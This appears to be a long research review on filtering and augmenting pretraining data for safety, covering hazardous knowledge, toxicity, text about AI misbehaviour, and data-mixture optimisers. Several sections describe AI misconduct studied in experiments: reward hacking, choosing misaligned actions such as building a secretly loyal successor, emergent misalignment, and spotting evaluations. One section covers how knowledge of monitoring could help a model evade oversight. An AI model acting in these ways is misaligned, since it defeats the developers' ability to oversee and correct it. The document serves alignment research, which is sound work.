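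Developers of the largest models may also struggle to get equally good labels. Rathi and Radford point out that their labels came from models far more capable than the ones they were training, and that such labelling models are harder to find as the trained model grows. This probably matters less for filtering by subject, since recognising a virology paper takes less skill than using it. It matters more for finding text that would teach a dangerous skill without mentioning it.

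Small-model results can also overstate the side effects of filtering. Rathi and Radford found that small token-filtered models were worse than unfiltered ones at recognising medical text, but the difference shrank as the models grew. Being worse at recognising medical text could make it harder to train the filtered models to refuse medical questions. The studies also conflict on whether larger models need proportionally more or less further training to restore what a filter removed.

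Engineering choices that work at one model size can cause problems at another. Roland and colleagues mainly tested a method similar to SGTM, which gives each specialist subject its own removable part of the network. Their code had a weakness in how it combined gradients, so they compensated by showing the smaller models the specialist text three or four times as often. They fixed the code for the 5-billion-parameter run but kept the extra exposure, and that model learned virology, the retained subject, better than the trend predicted. They found the cause because the result looked odd on a graph. An automated search over small models could easily add a similar correction, and the agent might not notice that the large run no longer needed it.

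All of these models are small compared with the models developers release. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, Beam took about 8,000 times as much pretraining compute as Rathi and Radford's largest model, and about 1,100 times as much as Roland and colleagues' 5-billion-parameter model. Rathi and Radford's largest model took only about 890 times as much compute as their smallest, so applying their trend to Beam would mean extending it much further than they measured. Roland and colleagues' models span a factor of about 10,000, which makes their trend a better basis for extrapolation. However, they trained only one model per method at each of the two largest sizes, and they say they have not checked whether the trend continues at frontier scale.

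## Toxic text: why removing more is not always better

A filter for weapons knowledge succeeds if the model lacks that knowledge, so side effects are the only reason to stop removing text. With toxicity, the developer wants a model that doesn't write abuse but can preferably still recognise it, and studies since 2021 have found that filtering helps with the first aim and hurts the second. More recent work suggests that pretraining on some toxic text may even make it easier to train the model afterwards not to write it. Toxicity is also convenient to study because a model of about a billion parameters readily writes toxic text, so researchers can mostly avoid the floor effects that make WMDP-Bio useless for small models.

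### What the early filters removed

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on C4, a large corpus of web pages, and on three filtered versions of it. They scored each document with Perspective API, a widely used classifier that estimates the probability that a text is toxic. Removing documents with scores above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05 left 85%, 57% or 22% of the corpus. They then gave each model toxic prompts and sampled 25 continuations of each prompt. The model trained on unfiltered data wrote at least one toxic continuation for 87% of the prompts, compared with 63%, 56% and 41% for the models trained on filtered data.

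By the classifier's own estimate, most of the removed text was probably harmless. The classifier scored only about 0.6% of C4 documents at 0.5 or higher, but even the mildest filter removed 15% of the corpus. Filtering the output was also more effective than filtering the training data. When the unfiltered model generated up to four samples and a second classifier picked a harmless one, the figure fell to 31%.

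The side effects were worst for minority groups. Toxicity classifiers learn from online comments, where words such as "gay" often appear in abuse, so they tend to flag harmless text containing those words. They also give higher toxicity scores to African-American English. Welbl and colleagues found that their methods made the models worse at predicting text overall, especially text by and about marginalised groups. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) reports the same problem with methods such as fine-tuning on non-toxic text. The models' writing got worse when the prompt was in African-American English.

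In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) measured how filtering toxic text out of pretraining data affects a model's ability to recognize it. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on C4 after using Perspective API to remove between 2% and 39% of it, then fine-tuned each model on the task they were testing. Heavier filtering made the models less likely to write toxic text but worse at identifying it. Question-answering performance on unrelated subjects also fell, by 2.7% on average with the strictest filter.

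The loss of training data is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A quality filter that removed 27% of C4 improved question answering by 1.2%, while a toxicity filter that removed 24% reduced it by 2.0%. In C4, documents with high toxicity scores also tended to have higher quality scores. Books are a likely reason, since they combine careful prose with swearing and sex. The models that were best at identifying toxic text were trained on data from an "inverse" filter, which removed the 8% of documents with the lowest toxicity scores. Each result comes from a single training run, but the trend across five thresholds is fairly consistent.

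### Adding toxic text on purpose

Longpre and colleagues suggested that, during pretraining, developers should preserve a model's ability to recognise toxic text, and then suppress its toxic writing afterwards. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a stronger version of this idea in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They kept the amount of C4 text fixed and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, to make up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the corpus. They trained a one-billion-parameter model twice on each mixture. Each run took at most 192 H100-hours, so all twelve would cost at most about $4,000 at the earlier rate of $1.75 per H100-hour.

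Before any post-training, adding 4chan text made the model's outputs more toxic, as expected. The team measured toxicity with Perspective API on a scale from 0 to 100, using prompts about demographic groups (ToxiGen) and sentence openings that tend to draw out toxic continuations (RealToxicityPrompts). With 10% of the data from 4chan, the score rose from 41.4 to 49.5 on ToxiGen and from 31.2 to 46.1 on RealToxicityPrompts.

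Post-training reversed the order. The table shows toxicity after supervised fine-tuning on example answers and after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers.

| Share of 4chan text | Fine-tuning, ToxiGen | Fine-tuning, RealToxicityPrompts | DPO, ToxiGen | DPO, RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.3 | 28.0 | 38.9 | 29.7 |
| 5% | 38.4 | 26.2 | 33.9 | 19.9 |
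| 10% | 37.6 | 25.8 | 27.5 | 13.0 |
| 15% | 37.5 | 25.8 | 26.9 | 13.2 |
| 20% | 38.2 | 26.4 | 29.3 | 16.0 |

Every column has its lowest score at 10% or 15%. The benefit was large with DPO but only about two points with supervised fine-tuning.

Li and colleagues also tried activation steering, which needs no further training. They found the 30 attention heads (components of the network) whose activity best separated toxic from harmless text, and pushed that activity towards the harmless side while the model was writing. Light steering brought the ToxiGen score down to 36.3 for the model trained on clean data and 16.3 for the one trained with 10% 4chan text, and the two models had almost the same loss on ordinary web text. Heavier steering reduced toxicity further but raised the loss, and the two models then performed about equally well on RealToxicityPrompts at a similar loss.

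The proposed explanation is that a model has to store more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions it uses for different concepts overlap. A rare concept may overlap a lot with common ones, and suppressing it then damages other abilities. Training on more toxic text should give toxicity a more distinct direction. In a toy network with 12 features and four dimensions, the overlap of a rare feature fell as the team added data for it. In the one-billion-parameter models, simple classifiers based on attention-head activity detected toxic text more accurately when the models had been trained with 4chan posts. The average gain was only about one percentage point, but more heads yielded highly accurate classifiers, and steering relies on those heads.

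The paper's claim to give "a definitive answer" on whether to filter toxic data is too strong. The team added concentrated abuse to a fairly clean corpus, whereas a developer has to decide whether to remove toxic passages scattered across the web. About 4% of documents in GPT-2's training corpus scored 0.5 or higher for toxicity, so the 5% row is probably closest to a real decision, and the benefit there is smaller. The evidence on jailbreaks is also weak. Under strong steering, an automated attack succeeded on 46% of 200 harmful prompts against the clean model and 38.5% against the model trained with added toxic data, a gap of only 1.5 standard errors.

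Open-weight developers have a further reason to be cautious about training on toxic data. Anyone with the weights can switch steering off, and the unsteered model is more toxic than one trained on clean data.

### Rewriting harmful text instead of deleting it

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the information in harmful text without its harmful form. Their classifiers scored web documents from 0 (safe) to 5, counting fraud, malware and violence as well as abuse. A language model rewrote documents scored 1 to 3 to explain the harm. For example, an image-gallery page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. The team turned documents scored 4 or 5 into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request, then rewrote those conversations as short essays on why the conduct is wrong.

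The team trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of the corpus, taught them to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuned them on harmless math problems, which tends to make models refuse less often. The team then measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only documents scored 0 | 43.8% |
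| Plus rewritten documents | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals | 25.1% |
| Plus moral essays | 20.0% |

Strict filtering gave the worst result. Maini and colleagues think that a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. General ability is unlikely to explain the difference, because the unfiltered and strictly filtered models averaged 42.8% and 42.7% on standard benchmarks. However, a five-point gap between two models is only modest evidence, and the improvements from the added text are more convincing.

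A 2026 follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, also found that base models trained only on safe text were the least safe under ordinary text generation. This is some support, though less than an independent replication would give, because all five authors had worked on *Safety Pretraining* and they used the same model size and much of the same data.

Labelling harmful text also helped. Adding the special marker described earlier to harmful passages, and avoiding continuations likely to lead to it, reduced the share of harmful requests answered to 8.4%, compared with about 30% when the team introduced the marker only in fine-tuning. Labels don't always work this well. Li and colleagues tried two older methods that write a toxicity score or label into the training text and then ask for harmless text at generation. Both roughly halved the ToxiGen score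 of a model trained on clean data but barely changed its RealToxicityPrompts score.

### Why removing medical text made refusal easier

These results seem to conflict with the refusal experiment by Rathi and Radford, whose token-filtered models refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model. The questions were common health queries, and the models learned to refuse them in one sentence. Rathi and Radford repeated the refusal training with three random seeds and got similar results when the refusal was a single special token.

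The benefit came only from token removal. With loss masking, the model refused medical questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model.

Rathi and Radford's explanation is that recognising toxic text is harder than refusing medical questions. After token removal, the model has not trained on words like "catheter" or the names of drugs, so it can learn to refuse any question that contains unfamiliar words. Toxic text is mostly made of ordinary words that are also common in harmless sentences. To recognise an insult, the model has to judge how the words are used, and filtering removes the examples from which it could learn that.

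This explanation fits the difference between removal and loss masking, since loss masking leaves the medical words in the model's input. It also fits the filtered models' difficulty in telling one medical specialty from another, because both are unfamiliar to them. It explains less clearly why the document-filtered model refused general requests almost as often as medical ones. That model still trained on medical words in the documents that the filter kept, so perhaps neither familiarity nor knowledge reliably indicated which requests to refuse. Rathi and Radford do not test this.

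If the explanation is right, a developer can roughly predict the effect of filtering before running any experiments. Removing a subject with its own vocabulary from the pretraining data should make it easier to teach the model to refuse the whole subject, while removing a manner of speaking is more likely to make the model worse at controlling it.

### What an automated search should measure

In Li and colleagues' experiment, base-model toxicity rose steadily as the share of 4chan text went from 0% to 20%, so a search that scored only base models would choose 0%. After DPO, however, the model trained without 4chan text had the worst score in the table on both sets of prompts.

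Steering may be a reasonable quick substitute for post-training every candidate. With steering, toxicity was lowest when 10% of the data came from 4chan, which is close to the best share with DPO. Steering is less useful for predicting the size of the benefit, which was far smaller with supervised fine-tuning. A developer should therefore repeat the final comparison with its own post-training recipe, and again if the recipe changes much.

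Scoring after post-training can create a new floor effect. Immediately after safety training, all of Maini and colleagues' models complied with almost no harmful requests, so the standard tests could not distinguish a good pretraining corpus from a bad one. The differences reappeared only after the mathematics fine-tuning. An agent should include this fine-tuning, or an adversarial attack, in its scoring.

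The search also has to try intermediate amounts. If an agent compares only the unfiltered corpus with the strictest filter, it may reject filtering altogether or remove far too much, depending on which extreme is better. Five or six evenly spaced removal rates would probably be enough, since Li and colleagues' curves are shallow near the minimum. The scores at 10% and 15% differ by less than a point in every column, so searching for the exact minimum would mostly be fitting noise. The best rate for a larger model is unknown, and Li and colleagues advise developers to find their own.

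Toxicity filtering needs more than one score. An agent told only to reduce toxic writing has no reason to preserve the model's ability to recognise it, so the developer should test for that ability too. The developer should also measure loss separately on African-American English and on text about minority groups. Such text is a small part of most corpora, so a large increase in loss there would barely change the average.

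The classifier that judges the models' output should also differ from the one that filters the data. Welbl and colleagues used Perspective API for both, so toxic text that it misses can pass the filter and also go uncounted in the evaluation. Their human raters agreed that the methods reduced toxicity overall, but after strong reductions they often disagreed with the high scores that remained. An agent that has already greatly reduced an automatic toxicity score therefore needs new human ratings before it continues.

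## Text about AI misbehaviour compared with hazardous knowledge as a target for automation

A developer who removes text about misbehaving AI systems mainly wants to change how the model tends to act, so the task is more like filtering toxic text than filtering weapons knowledge. A research agent could search for the text most worth removing, or for text worth adding, if a quick test on a small model predicted how the finished model would act.

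### How stories about AI might shape an AI

A base model continues a text in whatever way its training makes likely. When a prompt introduces the speaker as an AI assistant, the model has to predict what an AI assistant would do, and it has learned about AI assistants from novels, news reports and research papers. Many of these describe systems that lie to their makers or resist shutdown. Self-fulfilling misalignment is the hypothesis that such text makes the model more likely to behave the same way. (A misaligned model pursues goals that its developers did not intend.)

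Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, drew attention to the hypothesis in March 2025 with *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*. He proposed measuring the effect in existing models, then comparing remedies at small scale, and finally having an AI company try them at large scale. Tice and colleagues credit the idea to essays going back to 2022. Turner called it still "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

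The hypothesis matters in practice only if the model picks up behaviour from descriptions of AI systems and keeps some of it after post-training. A 2025 Anthropic experiment supports the first condition and casts doubt on the second. The researchers trained one version of Claude on invented documents in which Claude constantly games the measure of its success (reward hacking), and another on documents in which it never does. The first version cheated more on a difficult task, but almost every kind of post-training that addressed the model's behaviour then greatly reduced the cheating.

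That description comes from AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*. The project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems escape human control, and critics had said that publishing such scenarios could help bring them about. It replies that post-training influences a model's values far more than pretraining does. Claude, for example, mostly behaves like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be, not like the robots of science fiction. The project expects post-training to matter even more as companies devote a larger share of their compute to it, but admits it has no formal argument linking compute to values.

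The best argument for filtering text about AI misbehaviour is that post-training covers only some situations. In others, a model may fall back on what it learned about AI systems in pretraining, and autonomous agents will probably meet unfamiliar situations more often than chatbots.

### What Geodesic removed and added

Tice and colleagues removed nearly all discussion of AI from the training data of one 6.9-billion-parameter model. Their blocklist has 685 terms in nine categories. Some terms flag a document by themselves, including names of AI companies, names of fictional machines such as HAL 9000, and technical words such as "transformer". The blocklist also flags any document that contains both a word for an intelligent machine, such as "robot", and a negative word, such as "dangerous", anywhere in the text. It flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data. They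 replaced the removed documents with repeats of documents that had passed.

The team labelled 529 documents, of which 230 showed AIs or other intelligent non-human beings in conflict with people. It aimed for a list of terms that caught all 230 while flagging less than a tenth of the corpus. It accepted poor precision in return, and says the rule is probably unsuitable for a production model. The term "transformer", for example, presumably also catches pages about electricity supply. One flagged document was a podcast transcript that advertises a free networking course and then speculates about war with another intelligent species.

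Since the filter removed neutral writing about AI along with the frightening kind, the experiment cannot show which removal mattered.

Tice and colleagues tested the models on 4,174 scenarios written by Claude Opus 4.5, each with one aligned and one misaligned action. Claude based 2,671 of them on articles, essays and podcasts about AI safety, and the other 1,503 on a textbook. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own values. The team wrote the synthetic documents described earlier, in which AIs behave badly or well, only for the article scenarios, so the textbook scenarios serve as a held-out test.

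The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The post-trained models had no system prompt. The added documents made up about 1% of tokens throughout pretraining and midtraining.

| Training data | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | Post-trained, article questions | Post-trained, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% | 34.9% | 29.2% |
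| Filtered | 30.9% | 21.7% | 30.8% | 24.6% |
| Unfiltered, plus AIs behaving badly | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.9% | 19.0% |
| Unfiltered, plus AIs behaving well | 9.2% | 5.9% | 13.2% | 9.6% |
| Filtered, plus AIs behaving well | 4.2% | 4.0% | 15.6% | 12.8% |

Filtering lowered the base model's rate by 14 points on the article questions and 18 on the textbook questions. After both models received the same post-training, the filtered model's advantage shrank to four to five points on both sets. Post-training lowered the unfiltered model's rate by about ten points but didn't lower the filtered model's, which rose slightly on the textbook questions.

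The advantage was larger when the system prompt told the models "You are an AI assistant". The unfiltered model's rate on the article questions rose from 34.9% to 41.0%, while the filtered model's barely changed, at 31.4%. This fits the hypothesis, because the prompt does little more than name the character the model should play. But the prompt made no difference to the model trained on extra text about AIs behaving badly, which should have reacted most if the hypothesis were right.

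That model produced the oddest result in the study. After post-training, it was less misaligned than both the unfiltered and the filtered models. If Geodesic is right that early exposure makes bad conduct easier to correct, the result resembles the 4chan experiment, in which the model trained without toxic posts was the hardest to detoxify. Filtering out AI text might then remove material that helps post-training work. The evidence for this is weak because the study trained only one model per condition.

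### Why adding did better than removing

Adding text about AIs behaving well helped far more than filtering, and doing both made little further difference. Without a system prompt, the post-trained model with both changes did slightly worse than the one with only the added text. With a prompt telling the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, it did slightly better, at 7.3% compared with 9.3%.

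Tice and colleagues point out that their positive documents often show an AI considering a harmful action and then rejecting it. The filtered model had hardly any examples of AI systems facing high-stakes decisions, so it had little to learn from about either good or bad choices. Its answers on a separate personality test fit this explanation. They were close to random, which made the filtered base model look more psychopathic and manipulative than the unfiltered one.

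Adding text has side effects too. Across seven general benchmarks, the unfiltered model averaged 0.49, the filtered model averaged 0.48, and the model trained on positive documents throughout averaged 0.45. These gaps may be partly noise. The benchmarks mostly measure general knowledge and skills, so their average would barely show a loss of knowledge about AI, which is the most likely damage from the filter.

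Kyle O'Brien, one of the study's authors, has since written that the team did not make filtering a central recommendation because it brought only a modest improvement.

### What a two-option question can show

The unfiltered base model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, so it had only a weak preference for the aligned action. The model trained on extra text about AIs behaving badly chose the misaligned action 51% of the time, which suggests it had little preference either way. The unfiltered model also had the strongest tendency to pick an option by its position. The team asked every question in both orders, so a model that always chose the first option would score exactly 50%. This tendency could explain some of the gap between the unfiltered and filtered models.

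A capable model can easily identify the right answers. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when the system prompt told it to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when the prompt told it to answer as a misaligned AI would. This confirms that the questions separate good conduct from bad, but also that a strong model can give whichever answer suits the situation, so a low score is weak evidence about a model that has a reason to look good. The test could be more useful on small models than on large ones, the opposite of WMDP-Bio, because a strong model that already scores near zero has little room to improve.

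Better post-training can apparently provide much of the same benefit as synthetic documents. Tice and colleagues tested three public models of about the same size on their questions. Llama 2 chose the misaligned action 44% of the time without a system prompt, but OLMo 2 did so 17% of the time and OLMo 3 15%, close to the 13% of Geodesic's best unfiltered model. The OLMo models were not trained on Geodesic's synthetic documents. They differ from Geodesic's models in many other ways, but the comparison suggests that a weak post-training recipe made the benefit of the documents look larger than it would be for a developer with stronger post-training.

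The synthetic documents were also very close to the test. The team generated them from the article questions, with an average of about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The model did well on the textbook questions, which are a fair check against memorised answers, but Claude wrote both sets of questions in the same format and on similar subjects. The team also tried text less similar to the test, adding public-domain novels, including *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to include a loyal AI companion. These helped far less than the targeted documents, perhaps partly because many of their tokens describe plot and scenery.

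This objection applies less to filtering because the team did not build its blocklist from the questions. A model's answers to questions about hypothetical situations may still not predict how it behaves in real ones.

The study's evidence on this is mixed. Post-trained models kept roughly the same scores through another 728 million tokens of fine-tuning on harmless quizzes and Python code, so the changes were fairly durable. But when the team fine-tuned the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports tips, all of them developed emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow from training on narrowly bad examples. No pretraining condition was consistently more resistant, including those that had scored best on the questions.

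### Follow-ups in 2026

In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), OpenAI tested the added documents on a much more capable model, a pretrained one the size of o4-mini, its small reasoning model of 2025. Researchers trained one copy on about 340 million tokens of Geodesic's documents about AIs behaving well, trained another on the same amount about AIs behaving badly, and gave a third none of these documents. All three then went through reasoning-focused post-training without safety training, which could have masked the documents' effect.

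On Geodesic's questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, though with smaller gaps and much better scores overall. The order disappeared in more realistic tests. On most of the chat evaluations, the copies trained on good and bad examples scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the copy with no extra documents. On one test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing, the copy trained on bad examples did better than the one trained on good examples. On agentic tests, such as impossible coding tasks that tempt the model to cheat, the three had similar averages.

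OpenAI's researchers suggest that both sets of documents made alignment more salient to the model, so that it learned good conduct more easily in post-training. That would also help to explain Geodesic's odd model. If they are right, the most important thing is whether the training data discusses AI conduct at all, and removing that discussion would be a mistake. OpenAI adds that the documents might have taught the model to recognise evaluations, in which case even the better chat scores would be misleading.

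In September, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tried directly to break the method in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships, either by following a charter of seven rules or by maximising profit. They trained existing base models on synthetic documents about one of these motives, then fine-tuned them on 8,192 assignments in which both motives gave the same answer. In later cases where the motives conflicted, a model trained on 190 million tokens about the charter followed it 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13%.

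When asked about the charter in conversation, both models could state its rules and endorsed it at similar rates, although one had mostly stopped following it. An agent that scored candidate texts by asking models what they value would have missed this difference in behaviour.

Baines and colleagues also left two of the charter's rules out of the fine-tuning. Training on the charter documents raised compliance with the missing rules from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter one. Much of this gain depended on documents that showed AIs following those two rules, and the gain shrank when the researchers replaced those documents with general descriptions. Developers hope for gains that don't depend on such examples, because they add text to influence behaviour in situations that nobody thought to demonstrate.

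Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They found that training models on documents discussing the written specification of how they should behave substantially reduced misaligned conduct in agentic tests. Baines and colleagues also found that such training can steer a model when later fine-tuning is consistent with it, so the disagreement is mostly about how robust the effect is.

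Evidence on emergent misalignment also conflicts. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites an Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat in training became more broadly misaligned, and documents that broke the association between cheating and bad character prevented this. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on synthetic documents does not protect against emergent misalignment. O'Brien says that his group has had modestly positive results with documents that explain such misbehaviour away, but that the method is not ready for production.

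All of these follow-ups added text to already pretrained models rather than filtering a pretraining corpus, so the evidence for removing AI text still comes mainly from Geodesic's comparison of one filtered model with one unfiltered model. The follow-ups give some reason to doubt that the benefit would last. If 164 examples can override 190 million tokens of carefully targeted documents, the weaker influence of ordinary web text is probably easy to override too.

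### Text about evaluations and oversight

Some writing about AI misbehaviour could be harmful because of the knowledge it contains. Turner warned that training data might make a model better at getting around monitoring and control measures. Chen and colleagues proposed removing such text, and Tice and colleagues think filtering it is probably still useful. Tice and colleagues give the example of detailed discussion of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning, which could help the model work out when someone is reading it.

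People keep publishing text about AI misbehaviour. O'Brien points out that, without filtering, future models will train on detailed post-mortems of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. He says it is unclear how much a misaligned model would gain from these post-mortems.

For an automated search, knowledge of how companies supervise and test their AI systems is more like weapons knowledge than like stories about AI misbehaviour, because the developer wants the model not to know something and can test for that with questions. A small model probably knows little about this subject, so floor effects are likely and the search would have to rely on loss instead. Filtering would also protect less than it does for biology, since a capable model could infer that its developers test it even if it had never read about the tests, and an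 agent with web access could look them up.

Ignorance would also make the model less useful for safety work. Raemon, commenting on Turner's post, objected that one of the main uses he sees for slightly superhuman AI is to help align much stronger systems, which requires knowing how alignment fails. Turner replied that he did not need models to stay unaware of deception, because he was concerned that text saying that AIs deceive might strengthen their tendency to do it. His reply answers the objection for a filter that removes stories about AI, but not for one meant to keep the model ignorant. One compromise is to keep the knowledge in a separate version for safety researchers, perhaps using the removable network components that Roland and colleagues tested on virology.

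### Which target suits an agent better

The table compares weapons knowledge with text meant to influence conduct. Removing text about oversight would mostly belong in the left column, except that the useful knowledge it could also remove is about AI research.

| | Hazardous knowledge | Text about AI misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity of the boundary | Experts can name dangerous techniques, though ordinary biology lies close to them | Poor: novels, news and research papers all count, and an account of bad conduct may also teach good conduct |
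| Floor effect | Severe on question tests in small models, largely avoidable with loss | Not a problem at 6.9 billion parameters, but strong models already score near zero |
| Smallest useful model | Tens of millions of parameters for loss, several billion for questions | Unknown: 6.9 billion worked for two-option questions, and realistic agent tests need a much more capable model |
| Are late-stage tests valid? | Poor for removal | Useful for added text if the researcher measures after post-training; apparently untried for removal |
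| Does adding beat removing? | No: added false biology often raised scores | Yes on two-option questions, unclear for conduct |
| How easily can an agent game the score? | Moderately, for example by removing exam papers | Very easily, by adding text that resembles the questions |
| Cost to useful knowledge | Ordinary biology and chemistry | Knowledge of AI, including safety research and public debate |

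Hazardous knowledge would be the easier target for an agent that is only allowed to remove text. The agent can spend tens or hundreds of dollars to test a filter on medical text, using a small model and measuring the result by loss. The only published test of a filter for text about AI used models that cost $35,000 each, and it is unclear whether the effect would appear in a smaller model. In experiments by Baines and colleagues, documents had no effect on a four-billion-parameter model at any amount they tried, though their task was harder than a two-option question.

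AI behaviour is much quicker to work on if the agent is also allowed to add text. Geodesic spent about $500 to generate a billion synthetic tokens. By the earlier pricing rule, generating 500 million tokens, training on them late and repeating Geodesic's post-training would cost roughly $600 per candidate, about a sixtieth of the cost of a full run. An agent could try dozens of candidates in the time it takes to train one filtered model.

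But the agent would probably optimise the wrong thing, because the easiest way to score well on two-option questions is to write documents that resemble them. OpenAI's results suggest that such gains largely disappear once the model has to act. Hidden questions would help only if they had a different author and form. The agent would also need to test how a model capable of realistic tasks behaves after post-training, which would remove much of the speed advantage.

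Model size is the weakest reason to prefer hazardous knowledge over text about AI misbehaviour as the target for filtering. Toxic behaviour is clear in models of about one billion parameters, and choosing between two described actions may need little more ability than that. Training a filtered and an unfiltered model at Rathi and Radford's largest size, 1.8 billion parameters, would cost less than $1,000 in compute at EleutherAI's efficiency. If Geodesic's 14-point gap appeared at that size, a search over AI-text filters would cost about as much as one over medical filters. If both models scored 50%, the experimenter would have to check whether they favoured neither action or failed to parse the question.

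## Using data-mixture optimisers for safety objectives

A mixture optimiser is a program that sets what share of a model's pretraining text comes from each source or topic. Researchers have built such programs mainly to get a more capable model from the same compute. The programs learn from small proxy models, and some can compare a million candidate mixtures in seconds. A developer could try using the same method to find the mixture that minimises the model's knowledge of the forget domain.

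### How the optimisers work

The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes two nested problems. Let w = (w₁, …, wₙ) be the shares of n domains, none of them negative and all adding up to 1, and let θ(w) be the model that results from training on that mixture. The developer wants

w* = the w that minimises L(θ(w))

where L is usually the loss on held-out text. Every candidate w needs its own training run, so practical methods replace most of the runs with something that takes less compute.

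DoReMi, from Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), uses two small models to choose how much of each domain to include in a large model's pretraining data. A reference model trains on the existing mixture. A proxy model then trains from scratch, and at each step the program measures how far the proxy's loss in each domain exceeds the reference model's. It multiplies the domain's weight by e raised to that excess, rescales the weights to sum to 1, and uses them to scale the proxy's updates. At each step, a domain with an excess loss of 0.2 gains 22% in weight relative to a domain with none. Domains that both models predict well, or that neither can learn, have little excess loss, so their weights fall. The developer averages the weights over the whole run and mixes the large model's data in those proportions.

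Xie and colleagues used 280-million-parameter proxy models to set the weights of 22 domains in the training data of an eight-billion-parameter model. Setting the weights took 8% of the compute used to train the large model, which then matched the accuracy of one trained on the default mixture in 2.6 times fewer steps. The weights were not very stable, since a one-billion-parameter proxy gave more weight to a different collection of web pages.

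Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RegMix*, used many tiny models instead of two small ones:

1. They drew 512 random mixtures of 17 domains and trained a one-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of each.
2. They fitted a regression that predicts a model's loss on general web text from its mixture weights.
3. They predicted the loss for a very large number of new mixtures, which takes under ten seconds of processor time per million.
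4. They averaged the 100 mixtures with the lowest predicted loss and trained a one-billion-parameter model on the result.

The new model did better than all 64 other models of the same size trained on random mixtures, and the search used about a tenth of the compute that DoReMi's did. The method relies on small and large models ranking mixtures in the same order. In this test the orders were close, with a correlation of 0.97 between the predicted and actual rankings of the 64 large models.

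*Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) tested the design choices in such methods while preparing the data for Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Proxies with 15 million parameters or more ranked mixtures much as one-billion-parameter models did, but proxies with one million were much less reliable. The paper notes that the one-million-parameter models in RegMix's public code actually had closer to 15 million. The number of proxies needed grew in proportion to the number of domains, and three per domain plus three more were enough, which means 75 proxies for 24 topics. At the paper's chosen size of 30 million parameters and 3 billion tokens, these would take about 28 H100-hours, or $50, by the earlier pricing rule. That estimate may be low, because models that small leave a processor partly idle.

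More recent methods are mostly designed to get more information from each proxy. *RegMix-D* (Zhao, Miao et al., 2026) fits the regression to the proxies' losses throughout training, so that the mixture can change as the large model trains. It outperforms RegMix with a quarter of the proxy compute. *MixMin* (2025) needs only one proxy per domain, and *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) merges the weights of a few trained models to imitate a model trained on a mixture. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) treats the domain weights as uncertain to make them more stable during training.

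Data-mixture optimisers can fail even at lowering loss, the job they were designed for. *AutoData* (Meng, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that search over selection programs, used RegMix as a baseline on a corpus that Nvidia had already curated. With 24 topics and 128 mixtures, RegMix gave a loss 0.5% to 1% higher than random selection at all five model sizes. The test text came from the same corpus, so the original proportions were probably close to the best ones, and the regression's errors could only make them worse.

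### Safety as a constrained problem

Let F(w) be the loss on the forget domain after training on mixture w, R(w) the loss on the retain domain, and w₀ the mixture the developer would otherwise use. The safety version is

maximise F(w), subject to R(w) ≤ (1 + τ) × R(w₀)

where τ is the tolerance, the largest proportional rise in retain loss that the developer will accept. Alternatively, the developer can minimise a hazard score H(w) = h₁w₁ + … + hₙwₙ under the same constraint, where hᵢ is the share of domain i that a classifier considers hazardous. Calculating H needs no training at all, but it only measures how much hazardous text the model would train on.

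In a small example with invented numbers, a corpus has four topics. Hazardous text makes up 0.3% of general web pages, 0.1% of computing, 5% of biology and 2.5% of chemistry, and 1% of the corpus overall. The forget loss starts at 3.00 and rises by 0.05 each time the amount of hazardous text halves. Each topic's own loss starts at 2.50, rises by 0.08 when its share halves and falls by 0.08 when its share doubles. The retain loss is the plain average of the four topic losses, and with a tolerance of 2% it may not exceed 2.55.

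| Mixture | General web | Computing | Biology | Chemistry | Hazardous text | Forget loss | Retain loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 20% | 12% | 8% | 1.00% | 3.00 | 2.50 |
| Biology and chemistry halved | 70% | 20% | 6% | 4% | 0.63% | 3.03 | 2.54 |
| Best topic weights within the tolerance | 30% | 63% | 2% | 5% | 0.39% | 3.07 | 2.55 |
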